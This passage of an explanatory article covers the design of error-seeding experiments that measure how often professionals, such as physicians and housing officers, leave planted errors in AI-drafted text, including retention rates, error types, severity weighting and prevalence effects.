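# Designing error-seeding experiments on human editing of AI output

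## What does an error-seeding experiment measure?

An error-seeding experiment measures how well people correct AI-drafted text. Researchers deliberately add errors to an AI draft, give it to people to edit, and count how many of those errors remain in the final text. The idea is older than AI writing. A medical journal has sent its reviewers papers containing deliberate errors, and health researchers have added dangerous drugs to lists of prescriptions, both to find out how much trained readers miss.

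The newer experiments study professionals who edit and sign documents that an AI system drafted. The best-documented cases are in hospitals. An "AI scribe" listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note, which the physician reviews, changes and approves. Other systems draft replies to the messages that patients send through a clinic's website. More than 100 health systems use generative AI for those messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Signing makes the professional responsible for whatever the AI wrote, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how well they edit.

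Editing removes errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It is much harder to find out which errors get through, and how often, when the draft reads as smoothly as the editor's own prose.

### Why edit rates are not enough

The easiest thing to measure is how much people change the draft. Software compares it with the final text and counts the words added, deleted or replaced. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports such figures from a pilot of AI scribes in July and August 2024. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. In a separate exercise, physicians rated 356 draft notes and found errors that risked serious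 harm in 19. These two sets of figures cannot show how many of the dangerous errors reached patients' records. A physician may have left a note unchanged because it had no errors or because they had not read it.

A high edit rate isn't reassuring either. Yesil Science's *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (2026) summarises a trial in a children's emergency department, where clinicians edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing them. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the AI had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Someone who looked only at the 83% edit rate would have thought the clinicians were diligent and missed the 16 wrong expansions.

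The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its worth. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), volunteers edited video descriptions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written for blind viewers. In one draft, for an origami lesson, the instruction was to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a turn of 90. Changing one number fixes that error completely, but only one of 13 editors did it.

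Beliefs about a text also affect the edit rate. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, paid researchers to revise abstracts, some written by people and some by an AI. The researchers edited the human-written abstracts more when they did not know the source, but the difference largely disappeared when they did, even though the quality of the abstracts was the same in both conditions.

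### From source material to score

An error-seeding experiment measures whether particular errors remain in a draft after editing, rather than how much the editor changed. It starts with source material that a conscientious editor could check the draft against, such as a patient record, a set of accounts, or a video. Without it, a participant who misses an error may have had no way of knowing it was there.

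Next, an AI system writes a draft from the source material, and the researchers check it for native errors, meaning errors that the AI (or a human writer) made without their intervention. Once they have dealt with those, they have a clean draft. They then add one or more planted errors to make a seeded draft, and record the location and correct version of each. The check for native errors matters because an unnoticed one can confuse participants and distort the scoring. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built their prescribing cases with a panel of hospital doctors and pharmacists. Each case contained one drug that was unambiguously wrong for the patient, and the team chose every other drug to be unambiguously safe.

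Participants then edit the seeded draft, with the source material at hand, until they would be willing to send or sign it. Afterwards the researchers look up each planted error in the final text. Their main result is the retention rate, the share of planted errors still present, in any wording:

retention rate = planted errors still in the final texts ÷ planted errors in the drafts that participants edited

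If 20 people each edit drafts that contain four planted errors between them, the denominator is 80.

An invented example shows what the number includes. A housing office's file says that a tenant's rent will rise from £800 to £840 on 1 May and that the tenant has 28 days to appeal. The AI draft reads: "Your rent will rise from £800 to £840 a month on 1 May. You have 14 days to appeal." The researchers planted the incorrect 14. Housing officers might do any of the following with the second sentence.

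| Final text | What the officer did | Planted error retained? | Tenant correctly informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You have 14 days to appeal." | Left it alone | Yes | No |
| "If you want to appeal, please do so within two weeks." | Reworded it | Yes | No |
| "You have 14 days to appeal," with a margin note: "is this right?" | Noticed the error, did not fix it | Yes | No |
| "You have 28 days to appeal." | Fixed it | No | Yes |
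| No sentence about appeals | Deleted it | No | No |
| "You have 21 days to appeal." | Replaced it with another error | No | No |

Suppose twelve officers edit the letter and two end up in each row. The retention rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%. The other six letters no longer contain the seeded error, but only two of them are correct. Two officers deleted the error along with the tenant's only notice of a right to appeal, and two replaced it with another wrong deadline. The officers who wrote a margin note saw the problem but still count as retaining the error, because the tenant will still read "14 days". Retention therefore measures what reaches the reader, not what the editor noticed or whether the final text is correct. It also leaves out false corrections, such as changing the correct £840 to £850, which researchers have to count separately.

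### What planting gains, and what it costs

The main difficulty with waiting for the AI to make its own mistakes is that somebody must find all of these native errors to calculate what share survived editing. An error that both the editor and the auditor miss drops out of the calculation, which makes the survival rate look lower than it is. In the 2024 scribe pilot, physicians rated the drafts of their own visits, so an error that they failed to recognise was not counted. Serious native errors are also scarce. At the pilot's rate of 19 in 356, a researcher would need to check around 1,900 notes to collect 100 with a serious error.

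When researchers plant errors, they know in advance how many there are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions where Litvak had deleted information. An auditor who relied on the tools to find the errors would not have known about those seven.

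Planting also means that everyone faces the same errors. In a working hospital each clinician edits the notes of different patients, and a clinician with a good record may have been careful or may have had easy drafts. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, avoided this by sending 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On the first paper reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors. Because the papers were identical, the researchers could also compare the errors with one another, and they found that reviewers spotted biased randomisation more often than anything else. (These reviewers wrote reports and did not edit the papers, so the study measured detection and not retention.)

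As a compromise, researchers can give one AI draft to many editors and have an expert locate the errors the AI made on its own. Do and colleagues could count the origami editors this way. The design keeps the errors realistic and the same for everyone, but the researchers must accept whatever errors the AI makes.

Planted errors can be unrealistic. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the 100 planted errors compare with the mix of errors in real papers. A planted error may stand out from the text around it, or it may be subtler than anything the AI would produce. The number of errors can also be unrealistic. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, raises this objection to a well-known experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. But 12 of the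 40 test suggestions were wrong, far more than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. This limitation applies to some degree to every retention rate measured in a laboratory.

### Automation bias and anchoring

One thing that may go wrong when a competent person edits a flawed draft is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, which describes using the output as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (a commission error) and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag (an omission error). Lyell and colleagues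 measured both in 120 medical students who used a simulated prescribing system. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases when they had no warning software, and in 77.8% when the software was running but failed to flag the drug. Since people overlook many errors even without software, a high retention rate is not in itself proof of automation bias. People also defer to wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert.

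Anchoring is the pull of a starting text or value on what a person finally writes or judges. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated it with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Something similar can happen with wording. One of the volunteers whom Do and colleagues studied improved a description of the film *Tangled* by adding a missing action, so this editor was plainly working on the text, but still called the heroine "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel. Unlike a random number, though, an AI draft is usually mostly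 right, and staying close to it is often sensible. A retained error could come from anchoring, from accepting the draft without checking it, or from not knowing the right answer, and the retention rate alone cannot distinguish these causes.

### The patient-message simulation

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an error-seeding simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, which the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* and Medical Economics both summarise. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them, a task many physicians now do every day. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general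 advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the sick child.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians, or at most nine, sent each of the four erroneous drafts without any edits. At least 13 sent each draft with the error in place, so at least four physicians per draft changed something in the message but left the error in. Here again, the edit rate overstates how many physicians caught the error.

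Ninety percent of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy, and 75% rated them safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts may have contributed to the missed errors, since most of the 18 were error-free and the physicians may have become less vigilant as they went along. That is plausible, but the simulation could not test it because everyone saw the same proportion of bad drafts. It also could not measure how often the same physicians would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, because every message came with a draft.

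The 66.6% therefore applies to one particular set-up, and four choices in the design of a new experiment could change it. The first is which errors to plant. Errors differ in severity (how much harm they would do if somebody used the text) and in detectability (how likely a competent, attentive reader with the available materials is to notice them). The second is how many errors to put in one draft (the error density) and what share of the drafts should contain any (the error prevalence, here four in 18). The third is whether to warn participants that errors are present. The fourth is whether to compare the results with clean drafts or with a from-scratch arm, a group or condition that does the same writing task without an AI draft. Even if all four choices are made well, the share of errors that physicians miss in the experiment may differ from the share they miss in their own inboxes on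 a busy afternoon, because they know that researchers are watching and that no patient will read the reply.

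## Which errors should be planted, and how severe should they be?

The retention rate depends heavily on which errors researchers plant. In the children's emergency department trial, clinicians left in 18% of the unsupported statements but 73% of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. If one team had planted only unsupported statements and another only wrongly expanded abbreviations, they would have reported these two different rates even with the same clinicians and software.

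### Four kinds of error

The rent in the housing officer's letter rises on 1 May. If the letter goes out on 20 April, the tenant has 28 days from then to appeal, until 18 May.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong fact, such as "You have 14 days to appeal." The officer can catch it by looking up one number. An unsupported addition is a statement with no basis in the source material, such as "The increase will pay for recent repairs to your building" when the file does not mention repairs. The officer has to search the whole file to be sure that nothing supports it. An omission leaves out something the reader needs, such as the right to appeal. In a wrong inference, the facts are correct but the conclusion does not follow, as in "The increase takes effect on 1 May, so you must appeal before then." An officer who only checks the dates against the file will miss this error because the dates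 match.

The reply about the sick child in the patient-message simulation contained this kind of wrong inference. Its advice on stomach viruses was sound but did not fit the child's symptoms.

Omissions seem to be the most common kind of error in AI-drafted medical notes. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), a separate study from the patient-message simulation, tested two commercial AI scribes. Researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's lines aloud and a medical resident read the physician's, while the scribe listened and drafted a note. Two residents read each script for each product, which produced 44 drafts. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers independently sorted these errors.

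| Kind of error | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 55 | 33 |
| Unsupported or irrelevant addition | 3 | 7 |
| Wrong output | 4 | 6 |
| Correct but irrelevant or misplaced text | 4 | 15 |
| Total | 66 | 61 |

The 127 errors appeared in 31 of the 44 drafts, and 88 of them (69%) were omissions. For example, one note recorded an ear examination but not which ear was examined.

Biro argues that omissions may also be the hardest kind of error for clinicians to spot. A physician can recognise a wrong or invented statement while reading the note, but to catch an omission they have to remember what the patient said and realise that it is missing. That gets harder if they review their notes after seeing several more patients. The argument is plausible, but the study did not measure how often physicians miss each kind of error. If the argument is right, the residents probably overlooked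 some omissions too, which would make 88 an undercount.

Researchers could test whether editors miss omissions more often than false statements by planting both kinds of error about the same fact. Half of the participants would get a letter that gives the wrong appeal deadline, "14 days", and the other half a letter that does not mention appeals. Any difference in how often the errors survive editing would come from the kind of error rather than the subject matter. The set-up would also have to resemble the real task, because a participant with a full transcript can check for omissions line by line, whereas a physician at the end of a clinic may be relying on memory.

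The most common errors are not necessarily the most serious. *For the record* reports that 1.47% of the sentences in AI-drafted notes contained hallucinations (statements the AI invented), and that 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts were omitted from the notes. Raters classed 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning that they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, but only 16.7% of the omissions. That is about 0.65 major hallucinations per 100 note sentences and 0.58 major omissions per 100 transcript sentences. A conversation usually has many more sentences than the note about it, so omissions may still account for more of the major errors overall. An experiment on AI scribes that leaves out either kind would miss a large part of the risk.

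### Collecting, writing or generating the errors

The most realistic errors come from the AI itself. Researchers can run a system on material they know thoroughly, as Biro's team did with the scripts, collect the errors it makes, and copy one into a clean draft. *For the record* describes a good candidate, in which speech-recognition software changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask from at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes.

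Such a collection still lacks the errors that nobody noticed, and it goes out of date. The two scribes in Biro's study made significantly different mixes of errors, and vendors keep changing their products, so an experimenter who copies errors from last year may be testing people on mistakes that the current scribe no longer makes.

Experts can write the errors instead, which gives the researchers full control over kind and severity. In a peer-review experiment at the *BMJ*, reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised trials, each about a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and added major and minor errors. But experts write only the errors they can imagine, and they are poor judges of how noticeable an error is because they already know the right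 answer. The results can also be unnaturally bad. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the *BMJ* would not usually send its reviewers papers of such poor quality.

The third option is to have a language model insert the errors, which is much faster. In *Beyond Imitation*, a study led from Sakana AI, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) produced 1,164 altered versions of 257 AI research papers, each with one planted contradiction. But models need close direction. At first the researchers picked sentences at random and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite the paragraphs around them. Some of the changes contradicted a claim in the abstract and others only a trivial implementation detail, so the researchers could not reasonably count them as equal.

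### How ReXErr inserts errors into radiology reports

*ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail how to direct a model to put errors into written reports on chest X-rays. The researchers wanted data for training and testing software that corrects such reports. They did not ask people to edit the results, but most of the steps would suit an editing experiment.

They began with a list of errors. Radiologists had already marked the mistakes in reports by an AI model that was current at the time, and the researchers also consulted radiologists about the mistakes that people make. This gave them 12 types of error in three groups:

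- Content errors add a finding, deny a real one, or mention a medical device that the patient does not have.
- Detail errors change something already in the report: the name or position of a device, the location or severity of a finding, or a measurement.
- Language errors are typos, homophones, repeated sentences and contradictions.

Next, the method selects three types for each report, normally one from each group. The three content errors are equally likely, as are the four language errors. Detail errors are more complicated, because a report without measurements cannot contain a wrong one. A keyword search therefore checks whether the report mentions a device, a measurement, a location or a degree of severity. Some of these features are rare, so the researchers weighted each by the inverse of its frequency:

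weight of a feature = 1 ÷ share of reports that contain it

If, hypothetically, half of all reports mention a location and a tenth mention a measurement, the weights are 2 and 10. A report with only those two features would then be five times as likely to get a wrong measurement as a wrong location. The weighting only partly solved the problem. In the finished data, 6% to 7% of reports were assigned a changed measurement, compared with 23% to 38% for a changed location.

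GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then rewrote the report. The researchers told it to keep the report clinically plausible but change its meaning, with no more than one error per sentence. They also told it not to swap words for synonyms, because that would leave the sentence correct. For several error types, they added examples of sentences to leave alone. For instance, when changing the severity of a finding, the model was not supposed to change "no pulmonary edema" to "mild pulmonary edema", because that creates a new finding. The model often skipped difficult error types and inserted simpler ones, so the researchers marked some types as priorities.

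A second model, Llama 3.1, matched each sentence to the original and labelled it correct, wrong or neutral. Neutral sentences refer to an earlier scan and can't be checked without it. Finally, a clinician compared 100 altered reports with their originals and judged 83 of them plausible. The other 17 contained errors that neither an AI nor a human would be likely to make. Only one clinician judged the reports, so agreement between clinicians is unknown.

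What a planted error tests depends on whether it is consistent throughout the draft, as two published examples show. One original report described calcified plaques on both sides of the chest. The altered version put them on the right only, in both the detailed findings and the summary, so a reader would have to look at the X-ray to discover the error. This tests whether people check the source. In another report, the model changed the height of a breathing tube's tip above the fork of the windpipe from 4.3 centimetres to 4.3 millimetres, but left the correct figure in the summary. A careful reader could spot that contradiction without seeing the X-ray, so this error tests whether people read the whole draft.

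Researchers who adapt ReXErr for human editors would need to plant fewer errors, drop the homophones, and add omissions. The prompt asks for an error in every sentence where one is possible, and no editor would mistake the result for a normal draft. A modern language model would also hardly ever make a homophone error like "There is know focal consolidation", which appears in one altered report. None of the 12 error types is a plain omission, but researchers could create one by deleting a fact that the clean draft takes from the source, smoothing over the gap, and recording what an editor would have to put back.

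### Separating severity from detectability

People notice some serious errors, but how serious an error is can vary independently of how easy it is to notice, as four possible errors in the rent letter show.

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | "You must leave your home by 1 May," when nobody is evicting the tenant | The letter leaves out the right to appeal |
| **Mild** | "Dear Ms Pattel," in a letter to Ms Patel | The letter dates the rent review to 12 March, and the file to 13 March |

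How easily editors detect an error also depends on what they can look up and whether they usually do. A fabricated legal citation can look perfect, but a lawyer who searches for the case will discover the problem within a minute.

Suppose that a team plants only errors like the false eviction notice, and officers leave 10% of them in. The team reports that editors catch nine out of ten dangerous errors. But suppose that only a fifth of the severe errors the AI makes on its own are that obvious. The other four-fifths resemble the missing right to appeal, which officers overlook 60% of the time. The share of severe errors that reaches tenants is then:

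(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 60%) = 50%

The experiment would have underestimated the danger by a factor of five, even if the team had counted everything correctly. A team that planted only subtle errors would have overestimated it, reporting 60%. To avoid both mistakes, researchers can plant errors from all four cells of the table and report the results for each cell separately. They can then combine those results, weighting each cell by its share of the AI's native errors.

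Planting errors from every cell also helps to explain the results. In the *BMJ* experiment, reviewers found an average of 2.71 of the nine major errors in the second paper and 3.0 in the third, little better than in the first (Schroter et al., 2008). The corresponding averages for the five minor errors ranged from 0.85 to 1.09 (Houghton, 2022, *Keep calm and carry on*). Reviewers therefore reported roughly 29% to 34% of the major errors and 17% to 22% of the minor ones.

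That could mean people look harder for serious problems. But the major errors may have been easier to see, or reviewers may have noticed minor ones and decided they were not worth mentioning. Some may also have stopped once they had enough to reject the paper. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from a similar, earlier *BMJ* experiment recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the journal's editors wanted. Having people edit the text removes some of this ambiguity, since an editor who sees an error has to fix it or leave it in. But it cannot separate severity from visibility unless the researchers vary them independently.

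Some major errors were much easier to find than others. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified the biased randomisation, but reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

Teo and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a more elaborate measure. After their unsuccessful attempt with random sentences, they had a model map the claims and evidence in each paper, then graded a contradiction's severity by the number of steps between the altered passage and the paper's main claims. AI reviewers caught fewer contradictions as the distance grew, and the researchers took this as support for their severity scale. But authors usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so a contradiction of one is also easier to spot. The result shows that distance predicts detectability, while people who know what would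 happen if somebody relied on the paper would need to judge whether it also predicts harm.

### Rating and weighting severity

Those people might be housing lawyers and experienced officers for a rent letter, and physicians in the same specialty for a visit note. At least two of them should rate each planted error independently, with the correct version alongside, by judging what would probably happen if the text went out uncorrected. The raters should not know which errors the research team expects people to miss, or how often participants missed each one, because an error that fooled everybody may seem more serious or more forgivable than it is. The raters should record how often they agreed before they discuss their disagreements.

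Experts are less useful for rating how easy an error is to notice, because they have already been shown it. A pilot with real editors is a better guide.

Once the ratings are final, the researchers can turn them into weights and calculate a severity-weighted retention rate:

severity-weighted retention rate = total weight of the planted errors still in the final texts ÷ total weight of the planted errors in the drafts that participants edited

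Suppose two groups of ten officers edit a rent letter containing all four errors from the table above. Group A has a checklist of everything a rent letter must include, and group B does not. The raters give the severe errors a weight of 10 and the mild ones a weight of 1.

| Planted error | Weight | Officers in group A who left it in | Officers in group B who left it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| False eviction notice | 10 | 0 | 2 |
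| Missing right to appeal | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Misspelt name | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong review date | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | | 16 | 16 |

Both groups left in 16 of 40 errors, a retention rate of 40%. The planted errors in each group have a total weight of 220 (ten letters at 22 each). Group A retained a weight of 40 + 4 + 8 = 52, or 24%, and Group B retained 20 + 90 + 5 = 115, or 52%. Group B's letters were tidier than Group A's but much more likely to harm a tenant.

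The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the result. If severe errors had a weight of 3 instead of 10, the rates would be 30% and 48%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 29 percentage points to about 18. Researchers should fix the weights before they see any results and publish the unweighted counts for each error. A reader who thinks a missing right to appeal is 50 times worse than a misspelt name can then recalculate the rates.

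### Checking the errors before the experiment

Before using a planted error, researchers need to know that participants could find it with the materials they will have. The simplest test is to give the source material and the seeded draft to a competent colleague who did not help write the errors. The colleague is told that the draft contains errors, has plenty of time, and must point to the evidence for each correction. If the colleague cannot do this for an error, the error is unfair or the materials are incomplete.

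Omissions often fail this test. For the benchmark of 100 planted errors published in November 2026, Litvak deleted text from one psychology paper, including its disclosures about preregistration (registering a study's plan in advance) and its statement that all measures and exclusions had been reported. The AI reviewers saw only the altered paper, so a careful reviewer could have asked whether there were unreported measures but could not have restored the missing statement. An editor needs the missing fact in the source material and a reason to think it belongs in the text, such as a rule that every rent letter must explain how to appeal.

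Participants may also find the original version of a test text. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. According to Schroter and colleagues, these reviewers either assumed that the papers must be good or realised that somebody had corrupted them and looked harder. Researchers can prevent this by using unpublished source material.

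Litvak did not check the psychology papers for native errors, and so could not tell whether the AI reviewers' many other comments were right. A native error can also turn a planted error into a correction. Teo and colleagues took one paper's claim that a set of improved algorithms needed no more computation than the originals and changed it to say that they needed more. But their own AI reviewer's review of the unaltered paper had included the objection that the improved algorithms did need more computation. If that objection was sound, the planted "error" was closer to the truth than the original claim. Two experts who independently check the clean draft line by line against the source should catch most problems of this kind.

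Planted errors should also read naturally. Teo and colleagues asked human raters to judge 50 of their contradictions. The raters found only 8% obviously AI-generated, but thought 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. Editors might notice such a passage because it reads badly, without checking whether it is true, and the retention rate would then be too low. A stricter test is to mix altered passages with untouched ones and ask people who have not seen the source to pick out the altered ones. If they do better than chance, the errors need rewriting.

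An error can read naturally and still differ from the mistakes people make in practice. In the same study, from October 2026, Teo and colleagues tested their AI reviewers on 211 papers that had been withdrawn from a public archive with a comment explaining the problem. Their own system had caught more than 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, where a catch meant that at least one of four reviews mentioned the problem. On the withdrawn papers, it found something similar to the acknowledged mistake in 26% of cases and exactly the same mistake in 16%. The three other systems also did worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. The gap may be partly due to subject matter, since most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics and the systems were built to review machine-learning papers. Some withdrawal comments were also too vague to match against a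 review.

Both this study and Litvak's tested AI reviewers, not human editors, so neither can show how much easier planted errors are for people to catch than native ones. Teo and colleagues also used mainly 2025 models, and newer ones may do better on both kinds of error. Researchers could measure this gap directly in people by giving some participants drafts with known native errors and others drafts with planted errors of the same kind and severity.

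The last step is a pilot with editors like those who will take part. An error that everybody catches, or nobody does, cannot reveal a difference between two groups. Litvak started from a list of 62 categories of error, but the first errors planted were too basic and the AI reviewers caught them straight away. It took several more rounds to produce better ones, which required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper Litvak removed a statistical transformation that the analysis depended on, and in another the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main outcome. At the other extreme, NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. If errors are that hard to find, a change that made people more careless would barely show in the results.

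A small pilot can only roughly identify which errors are very easy or very hard to catch. If a quarter of all editors would catch a particular error, there is still a 6% chance that none of ten pilot editors does (0.75^10). A set without the very easy and very hard errors is good for comparing two ways of working, such as editing with and without a checklist, but poor for estimating what share of an AI's errors gets past its editors, because that share includes the errors nobody catches. Researchers who want to do both can keep these errors in the experiment and leave them out only when they compare the groups.

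## How many errors should be planted, and in how many drafts?

Suppose a team has ten tested errors and 20 rent letters. It could put five errors into each of two letters, which gives a density of five errors per flawed letter and a prevalence of 10%, or one error into each of ten letters, which gives a density of one and a prevalence of 50%. The team also has to choose the order of the letters, since an officer might meet the first flawed one straight away or after an hour of clean ones. Density, prevalence and order can all change how carefully people check.

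### Density within a draft

Planting several errors in one draft could raise or lower retention. An officer who finds a wrong deadline may read the rest of the letter more suspiciously, or discard the draft and write a new one, which removes every planted error. But an officer may also fix two errors, feel that they have checked the letter, and send it with three more. Some of the *BMJ* reviewers became suspicious, and others may have stopped looking early. Every test paper contained 14 errors, so the results cannot show which tendency was stronger.

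A realistic number of errors per draft depends on their severity. The two commercial scribes that Biro tested made about four errors per flawed note, but in the 2024 scribe pilot, only about 5% of notes contained an error that risked serious harm. So a typical AI draft may well have a few small errors but seldom a dangerous one.

Small errors can affect how carefully people check a draft, even if the researchers do not count them. An officer who notices the misspelling in "Dear Ms Pattel" may check the deadline further down the letter more carefully. A sensible default is to plant one severe error per flawed draft and keep any small errors the same for every group.

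### Prevalence across drafts

The best-known evidence on the effect of prevalence comes from luggage-search experiments. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe describes one in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Volunteers from the general public searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. The same 20 threats appeared among 40 bags in one condition (50%) and among 1,000 in the other (2%). The volunteers missed about 20% of the threats when they were common and about 40% when they were rare.

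There are two ways this could happen. Rarity might make people worse at telling a gun from a hairdryer, or it might make them want more evidence before they call something a gun. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two with a measure of sensitivity (d′) and a measure of caution called the criterion (c):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

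c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of threats that the searcher reports, the false alarm rate is the share of harmless bags they report as threats, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A hypothetical searcher with a d′ of 2 who misses 20% of threats raises false alarms on about 12% of harmless bags, and their c is 0.16. If they become more reluctant to report threats and miss 40%, but can still distinguish threats from harmless bags equally well (d′ stays at 2), their false alarm rate falls to about 4% and c rises to 0.75.

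The research on rare targets fits this second pattern. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%), drawn from 29 publications. Searchers were far more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, and their criterion differed by 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero.

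Rarity also makes people give up sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied how often targets appeared in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*. Searchers adjusted both their criterion for deciding that something was a target and how long they looked before answering that there was none. For an editor, the criterion would be how odd a statement must look before they open the file to check it, and the quitting time would be how long they read a seemingly fine letter before sending it.

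If editing works the same way, people who rarely meet errors will leave a larger share of them in but make fewer false corrections. An experiment with errors in half of its drafts would underestimate retention in ordinary work and overestimate how often editors damage correct text.

There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in editing than in luggage search, though. One is that housing officers are hardly ever told after each letter whether it contained a mistake, while participants in many search experiments are told after every image whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found that this feedback made the criterion shift larger by about one standard deviation. In two recent tasks, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, rarity produced no reliable shift unless people received feedback.

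Another reason is that editors can change their minds. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses of rare targets happened because people had got used to answering "no" and pressed the key too quickly. They knew they had seen a target, and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. An officer can usually reread a letter before sending it.

The size of the effect in the meta-analysis is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons were missing because their publications did not report enough data.

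Expertise doesn't seem to protect much against missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and when Wolfe's team slipped test cases into a breast-screening clinic's normal workload, they saw a similar rise in misses among radiologists. Editors probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but we can't estimate the size of that effect from the luggage experiments.

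The rarity of each kind of error may matter too. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in bags. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, but the gap is large. A team should therefore plant a mixture of errors. If it plants errors in only a tenth of its letters but always gets the appeal deadline wrong, officers may soon learn to check the deadline and nothing else.

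Practice letters should be clean, or contain errors no more often than the real ones, unless the team wants to test the training itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. According to the article, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. A team that trains participants on five letters full of errors, and tells them which errors they missed, gives them such a burst before the experiment starts.

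Airports use this effect deliberately. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, which makes threats more frequent, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance. Planted errors in an editing experiment likewise both measure how well editors catch errors and help them catch more, whether or not the researchers want that help.

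### What changes after the first error

People check an automated system differently once they have seen it fail. The clearest evidence comes from *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an experiment in which 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had all spent hours learning to find faults without the aid, and the researchers had told them that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should always check it.

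The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of the students had also seen one at the start. Within each half, some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and the others saw 20.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 followed the wrong advice | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| An earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

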